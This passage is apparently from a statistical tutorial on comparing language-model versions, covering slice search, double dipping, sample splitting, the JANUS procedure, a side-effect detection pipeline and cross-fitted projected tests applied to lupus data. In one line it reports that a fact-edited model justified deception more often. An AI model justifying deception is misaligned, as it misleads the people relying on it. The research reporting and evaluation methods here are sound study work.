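Choosing the slice with the largest gap also exaggerates real changes. Suppose New is 3 points worse in all 40 slices. The chosen slice will then show a gap of about 10 points. If the developer retrains the model to fix that slice and tests it on new prompts, the gap will probably shrink to about 3 points even if the retraining did nothing, and the developer could easily credit the retraining with the 7-point drop.

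Even if evaluators don't search for slices, they will exaggerate differences somewhat if they report only the significant ones. With a standard error of 3.2 points, a two-sided test at the 0.05 level requires a gap of 6.3 points. A true increase of 3 points can therefore reach significance as an increase only if the observed increase is more than twice as large. Berk and colleagues suggest that careless selection of variables may be one reason so many published studies report exaggerated effects.

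For a freely learned direction, two identical models appear to differ by about √(p/n) standard deviations, where p is the number of features and n is the number of observations. With 100 features and 2,000 prompts, that is 0.22 standard deviations.

More data makes these false differences smaller. With 100 times as many prompts, the winning slice would show a gap of 0.7 points instead of 7, and the learned direction a difference of 0.022 standard deviations. But the standard errors also shrink by a factor of 10, so the z-scores stay at about 2.2 and 10. An evaluator who repeats the search on the larger dataset will still get a false alarm from the 40 slices 87% of the time, and more often if they use the extra prompts to try more slices.

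### A simulation from another field

These figures come from idealised arithmetic. Doss, Weng and colleagues (2023) measured the error rate of a real procedure, with and without using the same data twice, in *A nonparametric doubly robust test for a continuous treatment effect*. Their test asks whether the amount of a treatment affects an outcome, such as whether more nursing hours change a hospital's risk of being penalised for readmitting too many patients. Hospitals with more nursing also differ in other ways, so the procedure first fits two auxiliary models. One predicts the outcome from the treatment and the hospital's other characteristics, and the other estimates how likely a hospital with those characteristics is to have each amount of treatment. *De-Biased Two-Sample U-Statistics With Application To Conditional Distribution Testing* (2024) describes fitting such models and computing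 the final estimate on the same sample as a form of double dipping.

The simulation had 100 background variables, each correlated at 0.5 with its neighbours, and a treatment with no effect. The researchers fitted both auxiliary models with random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. At a nominal level of 5%, the test that used all the data for both fitting the models and computing the test statistic gave a false alarm in 44.8% of simulated datasets with 500 observations and 53.5% of those with 1,000. Cross-fitting reduced these rates to 5.6% and 4.7%. It fits the auxiliary models on some folds of the data and computes the test statistic on the remaining fold, in rotation.

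The error rate rose about tenfold because the forests were flexible enough to fit some of the noise in the same observations that the test then used. This happened even though the forests were not searching for the largest treatment effect, unlike a slice finder, which searches for the largest gap. Doubling the sample did not help. The exact percentages are specific to this design, so they are a poor guide to the error rate of a slice search.

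With only four background variables, the false-positive rates of both versions of the test approached 5% as the sample grew, and cross-fitting only reduced power. So using the data twice isn't always harmful. The harm depends on how much freedom the first step has to fit noise, as it does when the number of directions increases from one to 100.

Reusing the data can also lead to too few rejections. *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Chau, Schrab and colleagues, 2025) includes a test of whether one population could be a mixture of several others. The procedure first finds the mixture that agrees best with the data. When it reused the same data for the test, it often rejected too rarely, because the mixture had already been fitted to some of the chance differences. Another test in the paper checks whether two sets of mixtures overlap. In one version that reused the data, the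 false alarm rate rose with the sample size. It also rose in a version that split the data in fixed proportions, so reusing the data may not be the only cause. A search for failure slices looks for disagreement between the model versions, so reusing its data makes false alarms more likely.

### When are slices only leads?

*Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2023) disputes that double dipping raises the type I error rate, arguing that double dipping can undermine a theoretical conclusion but is not a statistical error. The paper points out that researchers may use one test to form the hypothesis for a second test on the same data, as long as the two results are independent.

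Evaluators can validly choose a slice and test it on the same data if the choice doesn't depend on which model failed. For example, they can pick the slice where Old and New disagree most often. If the models are identical, each disagreement is equally likely to be New's failure or Old's, however many disagreements there are, so a test of whether New accounts for more than half of them is still valid. Picking the slice with the largest gap makes the test invalid, because the evaluator is then choosing the slice by the same gap being tested. Each of the 40 tests alone still has an error rate of 5%, but the evaluator reports the most extreme result, which raises the error rate to 87%.

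A more practical reply is that evaluators can treat an exploratory slice as a lead to investigate rather than a finding. This is sound if they report the slice without a p-value. For the medical slice, the evaluator could fairly report that New alone failed on 9 of the 100 prompts and Old alone on 2, and that this was the most extreme result among 40 tags. Readers then know that the gap probably overstates the true difference, and can judge the lead by other evidence, such as whether the 9 responses have an obvious common cause, as the Spanish reviews found by d'Eon and colleagues did. A developer may also reasonably delay a release because of a lead if the possible harm is serious and the lead is easy to check.

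Adding "p = 0.03" to the lead makes a false claim about how rarely chance produces such a gap, because the calculation doesn't account for the search that found it. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has the same fault. A program can still use p-values internally to sort its candidates, since the ranking doesn't depend on their being valid probabilities, but the top candidate's p-value is misleading if reported.

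## What does a single held-out split guarantee, and at what cost?

An evaluator who wants a valid p-value for a slice found by searching can use sample splitting. The evaluator randomly divides the prompts into two parts, usually halves, searches the first for a slice, and tests that slice on the second.

### Why the second half gives a valid test

Call the halves A and B, and let S(A) be the slice that the search picks from A. Suppose the test has a type I error rate of at most 5% for any slice named in advance. If A and B are independent, knowing everything in A doesn't change the probability of any result in B. Once we know A, S(A) is just one particular slice s. If New and Old truly fail equally often on s, then

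P(test rejects | A) = P(test of s on B rejects) ≤ 0.05

This is true for every A that leads the search to s, so it is also true on average over all of them:

P(test rejects | S(A) = s) ≤ 0.05

*Inference conditional on selection* (Neufeld, Perry and Witten, 2026) gives the same argument for confidence intervals. The argument allows any search that doesn't use B, whether the evaluator runs a program, reads hundreds of transcripts or follows a hunch.

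The guarantee applies to the slice the evaluator names. If medical prompts are no worse under New, at most 5% of the searches that pick "medical" lead to a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction only limits the error rate across all searches combined. Neufeld and colleagues simulated a contest in which one candidate had a real effect of four standard errors and the others had none. Bonferroni-corrected 90% intervals for the winner contained its true value in 98.3% of the datasets overall, but in only 81.1% of those where the wrong candidate won. They prefer sample splitting's guarantee but acknowledge that others may reasonably disagree.

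The evaluator can also use the second half to estimate the size of the change without the exaggeration that comes from picking the largest gap. But a significant result doesn't show that New worsened most on the chosen slice. If the result isn't significant, the evaluator still learns nothing about the slices they didn't test.

### What the evaluator has to fix in advance

The proof needs independent halves, and a random split of the prompts doesn't always produce them. In the running example, a random split would put about 10 of each template's 20 prompts in each half. *Methods of Selective Inference for Linear Mixed Models* (2025) points out that clustered data has to be split by whole clusters, which here means whole templates.

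Before looking at the second half, the evaluator must also write down a rule that determines whether any given prompt belongs to the slice, and choose between a one-sided and a two-sided test. Suppose the medical slice shows no difference in the second half, but the evaluator notices several failures on questions about drug doses. Narrowing the slice to "drug doses" and testing it on the same half would be double dipping.

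An evaluator who tests several slices on the held-out data has to correct for the number tested, but not for the number searched. With five slices, the Bonferroni cut-off is 0.01, compared with 0.00125 for all 40 tags.

Finally, the evaluator must commit to one split. Someone who tries ten random splits and reports the smallest p-value has used all the data to choose the result. If the ten p-values were independent, the chance of a false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. Because the splits reuse the same prompts, the true chance is lower, but still well above 5%.

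Kuchibhotla, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Valid Post-selection Inference in Assumption-lean Linear Regression*, doubt that analysts will resist this temptation. They add that using only one split could even be called irresponsible, since it gives up the chance to learn whether the selection is stable. An evaluator can resist the temptation and still check stability by naming the official split in advance and reporting the others alongside it.

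That check is worth running because even a valid p-value can depend heavily on how the data happen to be split. In *A note on data splitting with e-values*, Vovk (2020) split each simulated dataset 100 times. When the effect was moderate, the same dataset often gave a significant result under some splits and not under others. *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* (2025) gives a way to estimate how much larger another researcher's p-value might be with different splits of the same data. The p-values from many splits can also be validly combined. For example, *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (2024) rejects the null hypothesis if their median is below half the usual cut-off.

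### How much power the split costs

Halving the data makes it harder both to find the right slice and to confirm it. Suppose New's failure rate on medical prompts is truly 7 points higher and nothing else has changed. An evaluator who named the medical slice in advance and tested all 100 of its prompts would have about a 70% chance of detecting the change with a one-sided test. With only the 50 prompts in the second half, the standard error rises from 3.2 to 4.6 points and the chance falls to 45%. The evaluator must also first pick the medical slice using the other half, where any of 39 other tags could look worse by chance. If the tags are independent and have similar standard errors, the evaluator picks the medical slice only about 30% of the time. The chance of both finding and confirming it is therefore about 13%.

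A Bonferroni-corrected test on all 2,000 prompts would detect the same change about 20% of the time, so correcting for the whole search can be the better choice when the list of candidates is short.

The statistician David Cox studied this trade-off in 1975, and Vovk reproduces his results. In Cox's setup, one of several populations has a raised mean, and the analyst must pick it and find it significant. Cox compared splitting with a test that uses all the data and applies the same correction for the search that raised the medical slice's p-value from 0.015 to 0.46. With ten populations, a true effect of four standard errors and a 1% cut-off, the full-data test succeeded 82% of the time. Splitting succeeded 54% of the time when 20% of the data went to selection, 64% when 40% did, and 53% when 60% did. Cox put the overall efficiency of splitting at about 80%. *Evaluating methods for Lasso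 selective inference in biomedical research* (2020) cites simulations in which an even split was a good compromise.

Splitting uses the first half of the data only to choose the slice, although that half usually contains more information than the choice required. Data carving also uses the leftover information in the test, and Neufeld and colleagues report that it is strictly more powerful than splitting. However, it needs a mathematical description of how the search chose the slice, and they note that software for it is not readily available. Splitting is most attractive when nobody can describe the search or list its candidates, such as when a person gets an idea from reading transcripts.

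Unlike Cox's analyst, AI evaluators can often obtain new prompts cheaply. After the search picks "medical", they could collect 500 new medical prompts in the same way as the originals and run both versions on them. The standard error would be about 1.4 points, so a one-sided test would detect an increase of 3.6 points 80% of the time.

### JANUS: decoys and a holdout

*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) introduces JANUS, a procedure for deciding which error patterns in a language model's results are worth reporting. JANUS examines one model's errors, but an evaluator could apply the same steps to the score differences between two versions.

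JANUS starts from a fixed list of yes-or-no properties of the test questions, such as whether the question is long. For each property it computes a "lift", the error rate among questions with the property minus the rate among the rest. The first half of the data, the discovery set, then goes through a screen based on decoys. A decoy is a copy of a real property whose yes and no labels JANUS has shuffled among the questions, so that any lift it shows is due to chance. For a threshold τ, let R be the number of real properties with a lift of at least τ in either direction, and D the number of decoys. With L real properties and K decoys, the estimated share of false findings is

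(L / K) × D / max(1, R)

JANUS uses the smallest threshold at which this estimate is at most 10%. For example, with 10 properties and 200 decoys, six real properties can pass together if at most 12 decoys reach the same lift.

JANUS then checks the remaining patterns on the holdout set. It confirms a pattern if both groups have enough questions, the lift has the same sign as before, and the gap is at least 10 percentage points.

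The first test used 160 questions, some of them deliberately made harder. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to find a code in a document full of linked tables, and the harder questions required a chain of three lookups instead of one. The model answered 102 questions correctly, with an error rate of 65% on the long chains and 7.5% on the others. JANUS confirmed six patterns. Five involved long chains, so they probably reflect one weakness. The sixth was a lower error rate when the relevant rows came late in the tables. The lift in error rate for long chains fell from 67 points in the discovery set to 48 in the holdout, which is still more than four standard errors from zero.

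On samples from two public benchmarks, JANUS confirmed nothing. The model answered 84 of 150 questions correctly on MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and none of seven properties passed the discovery screen. On LongBench v2, a test of reading long documents, it answered 56 of 115 correctly, and none of 41 properties passed. SliceLine returned groups defined by combinations of properties, with error rates of up to 57% on MuSiQue and 93% on LongBench v2. JANUS had not tested those combinations, so its result doesn't refute SliceLine's findings.

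An earlier analysis of the LongBench data shows why a holdout is needed. In the discovery set, questions dense with names had an error rate 36 percentage points lower than the rest, with an uncorrected p-value of 0.008. This was the only one of 20 large lifts to pass that analysis's decoy screen, but the gap shrank to 5 points in the holdout.

### How often JANUS is wrong

To measure false reports, Repantis and colleagues shuffled the model's errors among the questions 50,000 times, which removes every real pattern. They compared JANUS with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way to limit the false discovery rate, which is the average share of reported findings that are false. Benjamini–Hochberg sorts the L p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest r for which the r-th p-value is at most q × r / L, and reports the first r. Both methods had a target of q = 10% and used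 the same holdout rule. The table gives the chance that each method reported at least one false pattern.

| Data | Benjamini–Hochberg, discovery | Benjamini–Hochberg, after holdout | JANUS, discovery | JANUS, after holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted difficulty | 5.4% | 1.4% | 11.0% | 3.3% |
| MuSiQue | 6.6% | 1.6% | 9.9% | 2.6% |
| LongBench v2 | 4.6% | 1.4% | 23.0% | 8.5% |

JANUS did badly on LongBench because it had too few decoys. If no pattern is real, the 41 properties and 100 decoys are all noise, and one of the properties has the largest lift about 29% (41/141) of the time. Then no decoy reaches that lift, so the estimated share of false findings is zero and the property passes. With 1,000 decoys, the discovery rate fell to 9.8% and the rate after the holdout to 3.7%. On the real data, Benjamini–Hochberg selected the same six patterns in the planted experiment and none on the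 benchmarks, so the decoys had no visible advantage.

The holdout rule is not a significance test, as Repantis and colleagues state. In a holdout of 80 questions split evenly by some property, a gap of 10 points is slightly less than one standard error, so roughly one false pattern in five would pass. In the table, when JANUS let at least one false pattern through discovery, at least one survived the holdout between 26% and 37% of the time. A 5% test corrected for the number of patterns that reached the holdout would have kept that to about 5%. In the running example, the same rule would be stricter than such a test, because a 10-point gap on 50 medical prompts is more than two standard errors. An evaluator who wants "confirmed" patterns to have a fixed error rate therefore has to run a test on the holdout.

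JANUS also misses most real patterns at these sample sizes. Repantis and colleagues simulated data in which one property truly raised the error rate. JANUS confirmed a 10-point increase in only 1.5% to 3.7% of simulations, depending on which dataset's settings they copied. To reach about 80%, the increase had to be 36 or 37 points with the settings of the first two datasets and 46 or 47 points with those of LongBench. The lack of confirmed patterns on the public benchmarks therefore doesn't rule out large weaknesses.

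The researchers also repeated the split 200 times on the same answers. At least one pattern passed in 3 of the 200 splits on MuSiQue and 6 on LongBench, so an analyst could have kept splitting until a pattern passed and reported only that split. In the planted data, by contrast, the long-chain pattern passed in all 200 splits.

### Hypotheses in words, tested on held-out prompts

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, compare a base model with a modified version of it, which is close to a version comparison. Their pipeline takes a large bank of prompts and sorts them into groups by topic, called contexts. Both models respond to the prompts in a context, and the test then has three steps:

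1. The pipeline divides the prompts into a construction set and a validation set, with all responses to one prompt on the same side.
2. A language model reads about 20 pairs of responses from the construction set and describes in words how the two models differ.
3. A second language model reads this hypothesis and one response from the validation set, without being told which model wrote it. It rates from 0 to 100 how well the response fits the description of the base model.

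A one-sided Mann–Whitney test then checks whether the base model's responses tend to score higher than the modified model's. The effect size is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen response from the base model outscores one from the modified model. An AUC of 0.5 means the hypothesis does not help tell the two models' responses apart. The pipeline applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 5% across the contexts of each prompt bank.

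This follows the logic of the proof, because the hypothesis is fixed before the second model receives any validation response. The pipeline also uses earlier test results to steer later hypotheses towards new themes, but this is harmless if those results come from other contexts, whose prompts are separate.

The first experiment compared a Gemini model with and without an instruction to adopt a persona, such as a Buddhist or someone who wants power. Pope and colleagues tested each of 36 personas four times, using the 35 contexts that concerned the other personas. On average, 34.6 of the 35 hypotheses passed the test, with a mean AUC of 0.94. At least one hypothesis identified the persona in every run. But only 65% of contexts produced a hypothesis that identified it, according to a judge model that agreed with human raters about as often as they agreed with each other. The figure was 10%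 for opposition to LGBTQ rights, which the model rarely expressed. So a hypothesis can pass the test by helping to tell the models apart, without identifying what changed.

The researchers then studied three real modifications. The table shows how many hypotheses passed, averaged over three runs. Persona contains statements about values and personality, BOLD contains sentence openings from Wikipedia, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions.

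| Modification | Persona (135 hypotheses) | BOLD (50) | TruthfulQA (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Removing knowledge of Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.67 |

The model trained on another model's reasoning stayed on topic more and rejected harmful requests more consistently. The edited model drifted into the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, probably because one of the ten edits changed an answer to the Albanian capital. It also justified deception more often, although its scores on a yes-or-no version of the Persona test barely changed. The model that had unlearned Harry Potter left more sentences unfinished and made more factual errors on BOLD, where none of the hypotheses mentioned Harry Potter.

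Pope and colleagues conclude that the pipeline doesn't report differences when there are none. Their main evidence is that no hypotheses passed for the Harry Potter model on Persona. A valid test should produce that result at least 95% of the time if the models don't differ there. However, the two models are not identical, and the test may have missed small differences. With 400 scores per hypothesis, the first of 135 hypotheses to pass needs an AUC of about 0.60. Pope and colleagues did not compare a model with itself, as Dima and colleagues did by splitting each model's output in half. At Pope and colleagues' average cost of about $0.09 per hypothesis, testing all 200 this way would cost about $18, not counting the responses.

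The Mann–Whitney test also assumes that the scores are independent. That is plausible for Persona, where each model answered each prompt once. But TruthfulQA has only 817 questions, about 54 per context, and the pipeline needed 120 to 400 scores per hypothesis. The researchers therefore drew 20 to 100 responses to each question, so a single question could supply many of the scores in one test.

When the models differ on individual questions in ways that would average out over a larger set, many responses to the same few questions can produce a very small p-value. The finding would be true of those questions but weak evidence about new ones. Because the pipeline picks at random which model's response to score, these repeats would do little harm if the models were identical, so comparing a model with itself wouldn't reveal the problem. The TruthfulQA counts in the table are therefore weaker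 evidence about new prompts than the Persona counts. A safer analysis would average each model's scores on a question, take the difference between the models, and test those differences with one value per question.

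## Which hypothesis does a cross-fitted projected test address?

Every prompt contributes to a cross-fitted test, so it regains some of the efficiency that a single split loses, as *De-Biased Two-Sample U-Statistics With Application To Conditional Distribution Testing* notes. However, a cross-fitted test can use a different slice or direction in every fold, so it is less clear which hypothesis its pooled p-value addresses than with a single split, which ends with one named slice. Of the three cross-fitted tests that Zhang and colleagues developed for gene data, only one gives valid p-values for the projected null in general. The other two test the global null.

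### The plug-in test

The expression levels of genes with related functions tend to rise and fall together, so Zhang and colleagues use the first principal component, which is the direction along which the observations vary most. Their sparse version sets most of the weights to zero, leaving perhaps 20 genes out of a thousand.

The test starts from two independent samples, X for the controls and Z for the cases:

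1. Divide both samples into M folds of equal size.
2. For each fold m, estimate the direction from all the other folds, and call it û_m.
3. In fold m, compute the average of every feature in each sample, X̄_m and Z̄_m, and subtract one from the other.
4. Multiply the differences by the weights in û_m and add them up, which gives one number per fold.
5. Add the M numbers and divide by their standard error, σ̂.

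In symbols, the test statistic is

T = Σ_m (X̄_m − Z̄_m)′û_m / σ̂, with σ̂² = Σ_m (V_X,m / n_X + V_Z,m / n_Z)

Here n_X and n_Z are the numbers of observations per fold, and V_X,m and V_Z,m are the variances of the projected values within fold m. The evaluator compares T with the standard normal distribution and rejects at the 0.05 level if |T| > 1.96. This is still a plug-in test, because σ̂ is computed as if each û_m had been known in advance, but it applies each direction only to data not used to estimate it.

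A principal component has no natural sign, because reversing all its weights describes the same pattern of variation. If one fold's direction pointed the opposite way from the others, a real difference would partly cancel in the sum. The researchers therefore flip any direction that disagrees with the first fold's. Their published code, *41 refined anchored lasso*, also matches signs before it averages the folds and computes a two-sided p-value.

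A paired version comparison has one sample instead of two. Each prompt contributes the vector D_i = d_i g_i, which is the score difference multiplied by the prompt's tags. The average of these vectors over fold m, D̄_m, replaces X̄_m − Z̄_m. With five folds, the default in R Project's *Anchored test for two-sample mean comparison*, the evaluator in the running example would learn each direction from 1,600 prompts and apply it to the other 400.

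### Why the direction's error cancels under the global null

Let u be the direction that û_m approaches as the data grow, and μ the true mean of the vectors D_i. The contribution of fold m is then exactly

D̄_m′û_m = (D̄_m − μ)′u + (D̄_m − μ)′(û_m − u) + μ′û_m

The term (D̄_m − μ)′u is ordinary sampling error along a fixed direction and is approximately normal in large samples. The term (D̄_m − μ)′(û_m − u) is the product of two small errors from different parts of the data. If û_m differs from u by 0.1 and the data vary about equally in all directions, this product is typically a tenth as large as the ordinary sampling error, and it becomes negligible as û_m approaches u. The last term, μ′û_m, is the true difference along the learned direction.

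Under the global null, μ is zero in every coordinate, so μ′û_m is zero however far û_m is from u. Only ordinary sampling error remains, and T has the distribution that the test assumes. The proof by Zhang, Lei and Roeder (2024), in the first version of *Debiased Projected Two-Sample Comparisons for Single-Cell Expression Data*, allows û_m to converge to u at any rate. They acknowledge that this may seem surprising, because estimates of a principal component usually converge slowly when there are many features.

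But cross-fitting does require û_m to approach a limit. Each fold is used for testing and also helps to choose the directions for the other folds, and a common limit keeps this dependence from affecting the p-value in large samples. A single split doesn't need this condition, because the test data are independent of the direction.

### How the error leaks into the projected null

The projected null for u requires only that μ′u = 0. The last term then equals μ′(û_m − u), which need not be zero, and the plug-in test does not remove it.

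Suppose half of the prompts are tagged "image" and half "text only". New fails 10 percentage points more often on image prompts and 10 points less often on text prompts. Each coordinate of μ is the tag's share of prompts times its difference in failure rate, so μ = (δ, −δ) with δ = 0.05. The direction u = (1, 1)/√2 gives both tags the same weight, so the two changes cancel and the projected null is true.

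If the learned direction is off by an angle e, it weights one tag slightly more than the other. The true difference along it then has size

√2 δ sin(e)

An angle of 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees, gives a difference of 0.0071. If the projected scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 and there are 5,000 prompts, the standard error is 0.0042, so the leak is about 1.7 standard errors. A shift of that size makes a two-sided test reject 38% of the time instead of 5%. (This assumes the same angle error in all folds. With five folds, any two training sets have three-quarters of their data in common, so their errors do tend to be similar.)

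Collecting more prompts may not help. Quadrupling the number of prompts halves the standard error. If the angle error also halves, the leak is still 1.7 standard errors. If the angle error shrinks more slowly, as it often does with many features, the leak grows relative to the standard error.

Zhang and colleagues demonstrate the problem with simulated data that have the same structure. Their two groups, of 500 and 250 observations, differ by +5 on five of 100 features and by −5 on five others. The first principal component weights those ten features equally, so the differences cancel along it. The angle error can go either way, so the plug-in statistic stays centered but spreads far more widely than the bell curve. When the two groups have the same means, the statistic follows the bell curve closely. The simulated differences are huge, more than four standard deviations for each affected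 feature, so an angle error of only 0.01 radians is enough to shift the statistic by one standard error. The example shows that the test can fail, but the failure would usually be much milder in a safety evaluation.

These false alarms reflect a real difference along the tilted direction û_m that is mistakenly reported as a difference along u. If an evaluator used a single split and reported the exact weights in û_m, the p-value would be valid for that direction. But it would be hard to explain why anyone should care about a sum that weights image prompts by 0.64 and text prompts by 0.77.

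The leak is harmless if μ′û_m is small compared with the standard error, a condition that the later version of the paper calls approximate orthogonality. One way to satisfy it is to put weight only on features that have not changed. In a simulation with 300 features in blocks of ten, Zhang and colleagues changed the means only in the second block, while the first principal component belonged to the first block. With groups of 250 and 50, the plug-in test for that component worked well when they used sparse principal component analysis. It produced too many false alarms when they used ordinary principal component analysis, because that method gives every feature a little weight, including those that differ.

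### The one-step correction

Zhang and colleagues' second test estimates the leak and removes it. The leak arises because the covariance matrix (the table of how features vary together) of the training folds differs slightly from the population's, which tilts the principal component. The held-out fold gives an independent estimate of the population matrix, which the evaluator can use to estimate how far the component has tilted.

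For a paired comparison, the evaluator estimates the mean μ̂, the covariance matrix Σ̂ and its largest eigenvalue λ̂ from the training folds. The eigenvalue is the variance along the first principal component. The correction for each held-out prompt is

φ_i = s′[(D_i − μ̂)(D_i − μ̂)′ − Σ̂]û_m, where s = (λ̂I − Σ̂)⁺μ̂

The bracketed term compares how the features vary together in this prompt with how they varied in training. The vector s converts this into an effect on the projected difference. Tilting the component has a larger effect if μ̂ is large in the direction of the tilt. The component tilts more easily towards a direction whose variance is close to λ̂, so the matrix inverse, marked ⁺, divides by the gap between the two variances. The evaluator adds the average of φ_i to D̄_m′û_m and computes the standard error from the corrected values.

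This works because the leak can be expanded as a Taylor series, like a smooth function near a point, and adding the average of φ_i cancels the first-order part. The remainder is mainly products of two estimation errors. In the two-tag example, if the estimated gap between the variances were 10% too large and everything else were accurate, the correction would remove about 90% of the leak, leaving 0.17 standard errors instead of 1.7.

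Zhang and colleagues require the errors in the means and the covariance matrix to shrink faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the number of observations per fold in the smaller group. The product of two such errors then shrinks faster than the standard error, which shrinks at the rate n^(−1/2). For n = 10,000, n^(−1/4) is 0.1 and n^(−1/2) is 0.01. The plug-in test does not need this condition under the global null.

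Without special structure, the errors are about √(p/n) in size for p features, so p must grow more slowly than √n. In the running example, there are 40 tags and each direction is learned from 1,600 prompts, so p equals √n. The condition applies as the data grow and sets no exact limit for one dataset, but a p this large is a reason for concern. With thousands of genes, Zhang and colleagues assume that most of the means are zero or that the covariance matrix has a simple structure, and they use estimators that exploit this.

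The corrected test also includes the uncertainty about the direction in its standard error. In the two-tag example, if the data were normally distributed with variance 0.09 along u and 0.045 across it, the correction would increase the standard error by 5%. If the variance across u were 0.08, the correction would more than double the standard error, because the data would barely determine which direction was the first component. Unlike the plug-in test, the corrected test gives a valid confidence interval for the difference along u.

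### Anchoring the direction

The first principal component is the direction in which observations vary most, which may not be the direction in which the groups differ. To look for differences directly, an evaluator could train a classifier to tell the two groups apart and use its weights, β̂_m, as the direction. Zhang and colleagues use the logistic lasso, a regression that predicts the group and sets many weights to exactly zero.

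Under the global null, no weighted sum of the features has different means in the two groups, so this direction has no fixed value to converge to. The lasso then often sets every weight to zero. In a simulation with groups of 100 and 50 and no difference between them, the most common value of the projected difference was exactly zero, which doesn't fit a bell curve. Searching for the slice with the largest gap raises a related problem. If New is a copy of Old, no slice has the largest true gap, so the winner is determined by chance in every dataset, however large. The plug-in test's guarantee therefore doesn't cover the winning slice when the two versions are identical, which is when the evaluator most needs protection from false alarms.

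The anchored test combines the two directions:

û_m = v̂_m + w β̂_m

The anchor v̂_m is the sparse principal component, which exists whether or not the groups differ. In most of their analyses, Zhang and colleagues set the weight w to √n and include the classifier direction β̂_m only if its length is at least n^(−1/3). With 400 prompts per fold, w would be 20 and the threshold 0.14. A classifier direction just long enough to be included would, after weighting, be 2.7 times as long as the anchor and largely determine the combined direction. If the groups differ little, β̂_m should fall below the threshold, leaving only the anchor.

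This works only if chance alone rarely pushes β̂_m over the threshold. When there is no difference, the length of β̂_m is on the order of √(log p / n), which is 0.10 for 40 features and 400 prompts if the features have equal variances. That isn't far below the threshold of 0.14, and the formula omits a constant factor, so an evaluator should check the error rate by simulation.

For a version comparison, the overall difference in failure rate would be a natural anchor in place of a principal component. It gives every prompt the same weight, so the evaluator doesn't have to estimate a direction, and it should be zero when the versions don't differ. The evaluator would add "all prompts" as a 41st tag and test a slice instead only if its gap in the training folds was clearly larger than chance would explain.

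### What the simulations show

Zhang and colleagues tested the three methods on data with 1,000 features and groups of 100, 300 or 500 observations, repeating each setting 1,000 times. They also included Chen and Qin's established test of the global null. To imitate gene data, they set each value to zero with probability one half.

When the groups had identical means, all the tests had error rates close to 5% in the larger samples, but the one-step test rejected too often in small ones. Its correction is unnecessary when the means are identical, and it depends on a 1,000 × 1,000 covariance matrix that can't be estimated well from 100 observations per group without strong assumptions. An evaluator with a small dataset could therefore get more false alarms from the corrected test than from the uncorrected one.

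The researchers then made the groups differ greatly on 20 features that the first principal component doesn't use. The global null was now false, but the projected null for that component was true. The one-step test's error rate approached 5% as the sample grew, while the plug-in test rejected too often. The anchored test and Chen and Qin's test always rejected, which was correct because they test the global null.

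In the last setting, the groups differed a little along the first component and more along the second. Chen and Qin's test had more power than the plug-in and one-step tests for the first component, but less than the plug-in, one-step and anchored tests for the second. The anchored test had good power even when anchored to the less useful first component, because the classifier moved the direction towards the larger difference.

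These data suit the method because the components were easy to tell apart. The variance was about 27 along the first component, 14 along the second and less than 2 along every other.

### The lupus results

Zhang and colleagues then applied the tests to blood samples from 162 people with lupus, an autoimmune disease, and 99 healthy people. They combined each person's cells of one type into a single observation, so that the observations would be independent, and used ten folds. The anchored test addresses the global null that average gene activity is the same in both groups. The one-step tests address the projected null for each of the first four principal components (PC1 to PC4). Zhang and colleagues report these p-values in the first version:

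| Cell type | Anchored test | PC1 | PC2 | PC3 | PC4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CD4 T cells | <0.001 | 0.047 | 0.316 | 0.943 | 0.004 |
| CD8 T cells | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.096 | 0.142 | <0.001 |
| B cells | <0.001 | 0.132 | 0.009 | 0.086 | 0.177 |
| Monocytes | 0.018 | 0.531 | 0.004 | 0.137 | 0.185 |

The anchored test gives strong evidence that lupus changes gene activity in three of the cell types, and weaker evidence for monocytes. The evidence about where the changes lie is weaker. The table has 16 component tests, so the Bonferroni cut-off is 0.0031, and only the p-values for PC1 and PC4 in CD8 T cells are below it. If we correct only for the four components within CD4 T cells, PC4 is significant but PC1 is not.

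The researchers nevertheless describe the differences along both PC1 and PC4 in CD4 T cells as significant. They had plotted only these two components at the start of the paper, leaving out PC2 and PC3 because the groups visibly overlapped there. Testing only the two that looked different would have been double dipping, but they report all four p-values, so readers can make the correction themselves. In the first version, they also state that the method needs no correction for multiple comparisons. That is true for the many genes within one direction, but testing several directions one after another does require a correction.

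The known functions of the genes also support the findings. In CD4 T cells, PC4 includes several genes that respond to interferon, a protein involved in fighting viruses. The anchored test's classifier used only five genes, four of which were already known to have roles in immunity or defence against viruses.

### "Something changed" and "this kind of prompt changed"

A small p-value from the anchored test means that New and Old probably fail at different rates on at least one tag. An update that made the model safer could also produce a small p-value. "New got worse on medical prompts" is a claim about one direction, so the evaluator needs evidence against the projected null for that direction.

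If the evaluator named medical prompts in advance, an ordinary test is enough. If a program learned the direction, the one-step test can support a claim about it only if the direction's definition doesn't depend on one dataset, as is true of the first principal component. The R Project help page *High Dimensional Mean Comparison with Projection and Cross-Fitting* states that a small p-value from the one-step test can indicate which component the difference aligns with. That component may still be an awkward mixture of tags.

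A direction defined as "the slice with the largest gap" is harder to correct, because the one-step method requires the direction to change smoothly with the data. When two slices have nearly equal gaps, one more failure can switch the choice. The direction then jumps, so there is no small tilt for the Taylor series to approximate.

Suppose an evaluator selects a slice separately for each of five folds, and the selected slice is "Spanish" in three folds and "medical" in two. The pooled p-value is 0.01. A large change on Spanish prompts alone could have produced this result, and so could a moderate change on both Spanish and medical prompts. The evaluator therefore can't report that New got worse on medical prompts, or that it got worse on Spanish ones. At most, the result is evidence that something changed, and only if the test is valid when directions vary this much between folds.

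Agreement between the folds doesn't make the pooled p-value valid for testing the slice they pick. If all five folds pick "medical", their results add up to the average over all 2,000 prompts. T is then practically the same as the ordinary test of medical prompts on the full dataset, which double dipping makes invalid. The p-value is trustworthy only if almost any dataset from the same population would have led to the same choice, so that the choice was nearly fixed in advance. For a claim about a named slice, the evaluator would do better to use a single split or collect new medical prompts.

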